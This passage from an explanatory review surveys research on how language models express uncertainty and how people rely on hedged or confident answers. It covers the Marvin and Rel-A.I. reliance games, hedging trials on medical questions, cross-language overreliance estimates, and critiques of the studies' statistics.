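Zhou and colleagues also want models to produce and understand the full range of epistemic markers. Written internet text covers only part of that range, so they recommend training on podcasts, news transcripts and ordinary conversations. The case for understanding more markers is stronger than the case for producing them, because a larger vocabulary would add more phrases like "I'm pretty sure it's", which people interpret in different ways.

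In the 2023 paper, Zhou and colleagues advise teaching models to express uncertainty when they are unsure rather than certainty when they are sure, because earlier studies had found that people relied on AI advice even when it was wrong. They also urge researchers to verify attributions, because a chatbot that learned to write "Wikipedia says" without checking would give users a false but very believable source.

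Finally, the 2024 paper proposes calibrating models to their context, so that a model for entertainment could speak confidently at a lower level of certainty than one for critical work. An organisation could run a short session like the Marvin game with its own users, measure how they respond to each phrase, and adjust the model through its instructions, examples or further training.

### Trials of hedging with real answers

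Kim and colleagues tested hedges on medical questions, where more is at stake than in questions about capitals. Participants answered eight yes-or-no questions and could use any source they liked. Most also saw answers from a fictional AI search engine, adapted from Microsoft's Copilot in Bing. Four of the search engine's eight answers were wrong. In two of the groups, half of the answers began with a hedge, either first-person ("I'm not sure, but it seems...") or impersonal ("It's not clear, but it seems...").

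| | No AI | AI, no hedges | AI, first-person hedges | AI, impersonal hedges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gave the same answer as the AI | 58.4% | 80.9% | 74.8% | 77.6% |
| Answered correctly | 74.2% | 63.9% | 72.8% | 67.9% |
| Wish to use the system (1 to 5) | n/a | 3.25 | 2.91 | 3.36 |

First-person hedges significantly reduced agreement with the AI and raised accuracy. Impersonal hedges had smaller effects that were not significant. People with no AI still did best, though the AI was wrong half the time, which limited how much it could help.

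The researchers placed the hedges at random, so a hedge carried no information about whether an answer was right. Hedging probably helped by making people check. In the first-person group, participants reported doing their own internet search for 34% of hedged answers and 23% of unhedged ones. When the AI was wrong, they answered correctly 52% of the time if it hedged and 44% if it didn't, compared with 33% in the group that saw no hedges. Some of the caution seems to have spread to the unhedged answers. When the AI was right, a first-person hedge lowered participants' accuracy only from 92% to 89%.

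Random hedging would look much worse with a more accurate system. If 95% of the answers were right, most of the extra checking would be wasted.

Steyvers and colleagues studied informative hedges. They showed 301 people answers and explanations from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o, and asked how likely each answer was to be right. They used the area under the curve (AUC) to measure how well people and models distinguished right answers from wrong ones. AUC is the chance that a random right answer gets a higher confidence rating than a random wrong one, so guessing gives 0.5. The models' internal confidence scored between 0.75 and 0.78, while people who read the standard explanations scored about 0.59 to 0.60. The models' internal confidence therefore contained useful information about their errors that the standard explanations did not convey.

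In a second experiment, the explanations began with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure", and varied in length. People were more confident when the wording was more certain and when the explanation was longer, although longer explanations did not help them spot errors. The researchers then simulated a model with honest wording by keeping only the responses in which the phrase matched the model's internal confidence. With these responses, people's ratings were better calibrated and better at separating right answers from wrong ones.

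Participants' answers to the multiple-choice questions did not become more accurate. Most participants lacked the knowledge to improve on the model's answers. When they changed an answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of the same questions. People can learn from a hedge that an answer may be wrong, but they also need a way to find the right one. Kim's participants could search for a better answer, and many did.

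### How much hedging is useful

Frequent hedging has drawbacks. People in Kim's study were less willing to use the system that said "I'm not sure", and impersonal hedges on right answers cut their accuracy from 95% to 83%. If a model hedges every answer, users also can't tell which ones to check, so they may learn to ignore the hedges.

Context-dependent calibration partly addresses this concern. A model that is 80% confident in an answer would state it plainly in a pub quiz with a confidence threshold of 50%, but hedge in a medical tool with a threshold of 90%. Hedges would then be common only where a mistake could hurt someone.

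Setting the threshold is difficult. Kalai and colleagues consider it impractical to match penalties to real harms, which depend on the problem, the application and the users, and they prefer to state the threshold openly. Zhou's trial session would suit a hospital tool with one kind of user better than a general chatbot, which the same person may ask about a film and then about a drug dose. Unless the chatbot said so, that person could not know that a plain statement meant "more than 50% sure" in the first reply and "more than 90% sure" in the second.

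A threshold can separate right answers from wrong ones only as well as the model's own confidence does. With an AUC of about 0.75, as in the experiments by Steyvers and colleagues, some wrong answers would still appear as plain statements and some right ones would include a hedge. Kim and colleagues advise companies to test their wording on users before release, and regulators to avoid blanket requirements on expressing uncertainty until there is more research.

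## Reliance across contexts and languages, 2024 to 2025

The Marvin game measured how people respond to phrases from one agent. Zhou, Hwang and colleagues then turned the game into a general method for measuring reliance in *REL-A.I.* (2024). They used the method, called Rel-A.I. (pronounced "rely"), to test whether people's responses change with the agent's usual behavior, its politeness or the subject.

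They argue that a model can be linguistically calibrated and still lead people to rely on it unsafely, because calibration doesn't measure how readers respond. Suppose two chatbots both write "I'm pretty sure it's" before answers that are right 70% of the time, so they are equally well calibrated on that phrase. If people act on it more often with one chatbot than with the other, and the stakes are the same, they are relying on at least one of them too much or too little, but a calibration score would not show this.

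### The adapted game

Like the control group in the Marvin game, players see a trivia question and only the opening of the agent's reply, not the answer. The choice and scoring are the same as in the full Marvin game, and players know their points do not affect their pay.

The openings are the markers that the nine 2023 chatbots produced most often. Zhou and colleagues left out plain statements because people nearly always rely on them. Omitting them makes the game more sensitive to context, but most unprompted answers were plain statements.

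Each person plays with at least two agents. People differ widely in how they read a word like "likely", so comparing separate groups would take many participants. Comparing one person's choices across agents removes much of that variation. Afterwards, players rate each agent's warmth, competence and humanlikeness from 1 to 5, and say whether they would rather play another round with that agent or alone.

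The October 2024 preprint describes three experiments, each with 50 new participants.

### Confident and unconfident agents

One experiment tested whether an agent's usual level of confidence changes how people read its moderate markers. Two agents answered the same 30 geography questions and used moderate markers on 20. On the other ten, the confident agent used strengtheners and the unconfident agent used weakeners. The table shows how often people relied on each agent. The last row is calculated from the others.

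| Marker | Confident agent | Unconfident agent |
|---|---|---|
| Strengthener | 95.2% | not used |
| Moderate marker | 52.4% | 57.4% |
| Weakener | not used | 9.6% |
| All 30 answers | 67% | 41% |

People relied on moderate markers five percentage points more when they came from the unconfident agent. (The preprint's text gives different percentages, 49% and 54%, but the same gap.) Reliance rose 20 points for "I'm pretty sure it's" and 18 points for "I think it's". Contrast may be the reason, since "pretty sure" was the confident agent's weakest expression and the unconfident agent's strongest.

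The evidence is weaker than the t statistic of −62 that Zhou and colleagues report would suggest. Fifty people made 20 choices with each agent, which gives only 1,000 choices per agent, and a five-point gap between two samples of that size is about 2.2 standard errors. The reported statistic is probably so large because they treated 1,000 random resamples of the data as 1,000 new observations. My estimate is rough because it ignores that the same people played with both agents, which could make the result stronger, and that one person's choices tend to be alike, which could make it weaker. The effect is still believable, because Schuster and Degen had already found that listeners quickly adapt to how a particular speaker uses expressions of uncertainty.

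The effect is also much smaller than that of the markers themselves. Replacing ten strengtheners with ten weakeners cut total reliance from 67% to 41%, even though people trusted the moderate markers slightly more.

Players rated the unconfident agent as less competent (2.45 against 3.35), and only 39.8% would work with it again, compared with 74% for the confident one. This is a commercial problem for Zhou's proposal that models volunteer their doubts. But the unconfident agent always sounded unsure, so a model that hedged only where it was likely to be wrong might do better.

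### Subjects and greetings

Another experiment used five agents, each answering questions from one subject. People relied on the same phrases more in mathematics than in law:

| Marker | Mathematics | Law |
|---|---|---|
| Strengthener | 90.1% | 83.3% |
| Moderate marker | 58.5% | 49.6% |
| Weakener | 14.6% | 7.3% |

Abstract algebra resembled mathematics on moderate markers and weakeners, while philosophy and world religion were closer to law. With each marker weighted by how often it appeared, people relied on about 55% of answers in the two mathematical subjects and 49% in the other three. Zhou and colleagues round this up to "10% more" in their abstract. They suggest that people think of computers as good at calculation. People may also have felt less able to solve an algebra problem themselves. The experiment can't show whether the extra reliance was a mistake, since that depends on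 whether the model is better at mathematics than at law.

The paper's best-known figure comes from its experiment on greetings, which also produced its weakest result. Two agents used the same markers, but one began half of its replies with a greeting such as "I'm happy to help!" The greetings raised ratings of warmth by 33% and of competence by 8%, but raised reliance by 1.68%. With 30 choices per person for each agent, the increase in reliance is about one standard error by the same rough method, so greetings may not have changed reliance.

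The headline figure of 30% comes from a different comparison, in which Zhou and colleagues grouped participants by how much more competent they found the greeting agent than the other one. Reliance differed by 30% between the groups. Participants gave these ratings after playing, so someone who relied on the agent a lot might have rated it as competent because of that, or might have liked it from the start.

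In the version published at NAACL, a computational linguistics conference, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2025) report nine studies with 450 participants. They write in the abstract that polite openings cause people to see a model as more competent "and in turn, rely 30% more" on it. The 2024 data support a link between perceived competence and reliance, but not the claim that greetings increase reliance by 30%. The six additional studies may have strengthened the evidence for causation, though the abstract gives no average effect for greetings.

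### Testing reliance before release

Zhou and colleagues had already suggested trial sessions for adjusting a model's wording. In Rel-A.I., they urge companies to measure reliance before each release. A developer could run trials with the phrases that the old and new versions write most often and see whether people's reliance changes. This could catch problems that other tests miss, such as a friendlier tone that changes what users do without affecting the model's accuracy or calibration. Zhou also argues in her dissertation for evaluating how people act on a model's language as well as the quality of that language.

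Such a test would need more people than the experiments had. A developer would need about 11,000 choices per version, or roughly 365 people making 30 choices each, to detect a change of 1.68 points with 80% power. A large company could afford that, and a change of one or two points could matter for a product with hundreds of millions of users.

The developer would also need to know how often the model is wrong. If a new version is more accurate, people should rely on it more, so a rise in reliance is not a warning sign by itself.

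### Five languages

In *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025) combined the two measurements. They tested OpenAI's GPT-4o and two sizes of Meta's Llama 3.1 in English, French, German, Japanese and Mandarin, using the same 7,494 MMLU exam questions in each language. Each prompt included ten worked examples in random order, five with a phrase of certainty and five with a phrase of doubt. The models therefore learned from the examples to add such a phrase, but not when to hedge.

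The models' use of strengtheners and weakeners roughly matched what linguists have found about speakers of each language. Strengtheners made up 42% of GPT-4o's markers in English, 53% in German and 80% in Mandarin, while weakeners made up 59% in Japanese.

The researchers then had bilingual people play the Rel-A.I. game in English and in French, German or Japanese, with 45 people for each pair. They left out Mandarin because the models produced too few weakeners in it. To estimate the danger, they multiplied how often people relied on strengtheners by how often strengthener answers were wrong:

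overreliance risk = P(rely | strengthener) × P(wrong | strengthener)

For GPT-4o, the figures are:

| | English | French | German | Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People rely on a strengthener | 66.34% | 54.54% | 61.90% | 78.91% |
| A strengthener answer is wrong | 11.26% | 15.97% | 15.42% | 14.85% |
| Overreliance risk | 7.47% | 8.71% | 9.55% | 11.72% |

When GPT-4o sounds certain in Japanese, the estimated chance that a reader will accept a wrong answer is nearly 1.6 times as high as in English. More hedging in Japanese may not protect readers, because the same bilingual people relied on every type of marker more in Japanese than in English.

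These risks apply only to answers with a strengthener, which are less common in Japanese. Multiplying by the share of strengtheners gives a risk per marked answer of about 3.1% in English and 5.1% in German. In Japanese it is at most 4.8%, since no more than 41% of the markers can be strengtheners. On this measure, German may be riskier than Japanese. A full estimate would also count the wrong answers that people accept despite a hedge:

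total risk = Σ share_k × P(wrong | k) × P(rely | k)

where k runs over strengtheners, moderate markers and weakeners. Rathi and colleagues calculate only the part for strengtheners, and the rest could put Japanese back on top.

The formula also multiplies error rates from university and professional exams by reliance rates from geography trivia. This assumes that people would rely on GPT-4o's exam answers as often as on trivia answers they couldn't see, and that they would accept wrong answers as readily as right ones.

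Annotators also classed the Japanese for "I think it's X" as a weakener, but the equivalent phrases in French and German as moderate. If Japanese speakers use "I think" out of politeness, they are right to read less doubt into it, and the "weakener" label makes them appear to discount hedges more than they do.

### Error rates in 2023 and 2024

Across the five languages, an average of 15.22% of GPT-4o's strengthener answers were wrong. Zhou and colleagues found a far higher rate, 47%, for the nine models from 2023, but much of the improvement comes from GPT-4o's higher overall accuracy. The next table compares the English results. The overall error rate for the 2023 models was estimated earlier from their published figures.

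| | All answers wrong | Strengthener answers wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nine models from 2023 | about 55% | 47% |
| GPT-4o | 19% | 11% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 33% | 36% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 41% | 38% |

GPT-4o's strengtheners seem to carry more information than those of the older models, since its answers are about two fifths less likely to be wrong when they include one. The Llama models' strengtheners carry almost none. In German, Llama-3.1-8B got only 23% of the questions right, slightly worse than guessing, so its 77% error rate after strengtheners mostly shows that it couldn't do the test.

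The prompts also changed. Many of the 2023 prompts asked for a marker, while the later ones gave examples to imitate. GPT-4o often didn't follow the examples, adding a marker to only 29% of its English answers, compared with 89% in French. Rathi and colleagues excluded answers without a marker, so the 11% figure covers a minority of GPT-4o's English answers, possibly to unusually easy or hard questions. All three models date from 2024, so these rates can't be assumed to hold for current models.

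### What a game of opening phrases leaves out

Hiding the answer lets researchers isolate the effect of a phrase, but people using a chatbot normally see the answer and can judge it. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and mitigating overreliance is necessary for building human-compatible AI*, review measures that take a person's own judgment into account. One is the switch fraction, the share of cases in which people drop their first answer for the AI's. Another, for numerical estimates, is the weight of advice:

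weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (AI's estimate − first estimate)

Someone who first guesses 100, sees the AI suggest 200 and settles on 150 has given the advice a weight of 0.5. Rel-A.I. players give no first answer, so neither measure can be calculated for them.

*AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026) studied a live trivia tournament with 23 experienced players and 16 AI agents. On some questions, teams answered by themselves, then saw two agents' answers, confidence scores and explanations before giving a final answer. Teams replaced a correct answer with an agent's wrong one in only 1.5% of cases, and missed a chance to adopt a correct one in 3.7%. The rate of missed chances rose to 60.7% when one of the agents agreed with a team's wrong first answer. (The figures in the preprint are slightly higher.) So for experts, the main danger was an AI that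 confirmed their own mistake, which can't happen in a game where nobody gives an answer before seeing the AI's.

Gor and colleagues also measured a decision closer to the one in Rel-A.I. On other questions, the agents could answer for the team unless the players had muted them beforehand. Eight of the nine teams gained points by muting, but 73% of the decisions to mute came later than they should have. The players rarely accepted a wrong answer they could read, but they were slow to stop trusting an agent whose answers they couldn't check in advance.

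In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) gave 192 people full answers to medical questions, along with links and a search tool. Some participants saw no uncertainty information, while others saw a score for the whole answer, scores for each step of the reasoning, or shading on uncertain words. The shading made people agree with the AI more. The scores for each step made them less confident in their own answers, but also less likely to search or open links. None of the displays reliably improved accuracy. The displays also differed in design and in how uncertainty was estimated, so the level of detail may not be the only cause of these effects. Still, a test that offers only "use it" or "look it up later" would miss people who study the uncertainty information instead of checking the facts.

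Longer tasks make it harder to tell whether someone has relied on the AI. In *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, Liu, Qinyi Zhou (not Kaitlyn) and colleagues (2026) planted false information in a chatbot's replies. They had 77 people use it to solve a quiz, summarise an article and plan a trip, then counted the planted errors left in the finished work. People who kept more errors tended to copy and paste whole sections and skip reading the task first. Some hesitated and asked the chatbot follow-up questions, but accepted the false information anyway.

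That finding makes the best evidence from everyday use harder to interpret. Biswas and Lin (2026), in *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, studied 489,283 pairs of chatbot answers and user replies from two collections of real conversations. When users replied to a checkable claim or recommendation, they questioned or disputed it 28.7% of the time. They tended to do both more often when the answer expressed uncertainty, which fits Zhou's view that hedges make people check. But the conversations don't show who searched elsewhere or whether the answers were right, and Liu's participants show that someone can question an answer and still use it. The uncertain answers may also have been responses to harder questions, where people would have queried the answer anyway.

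Ibrahim and colleagues propose judging reliance by its outcome, so a person overrelies if they use a model and fail to achieve their goal. This definition suits open-ended work, where no single answer is correct, but it also counts a sensible decision to use a model as overreliance if the person happens to fail.

They also argue that overreliance will not fade as models improve, because the remaining errors become harder to notice. This is a good argument for continued testing in medicine or law, where one error can do serious harm. For everyday questions, rarer errors may not be worth looking for.

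The choice of participants limits all such tests. In *Attention to Non-Adopters*, Zhou, Gligorić and colleagues (2025) note that 66% of Americans had never used ChatGPT as of June 2025, while only 5% of US online crowdworkers had never used a chat model. They found that non-users cared more about help with physical tasks and caregiving, which developers rarely test. Rel-A.I. recruits its participants from the crowdwork site Prolific, so its results mostly describe people already used to chatbots.
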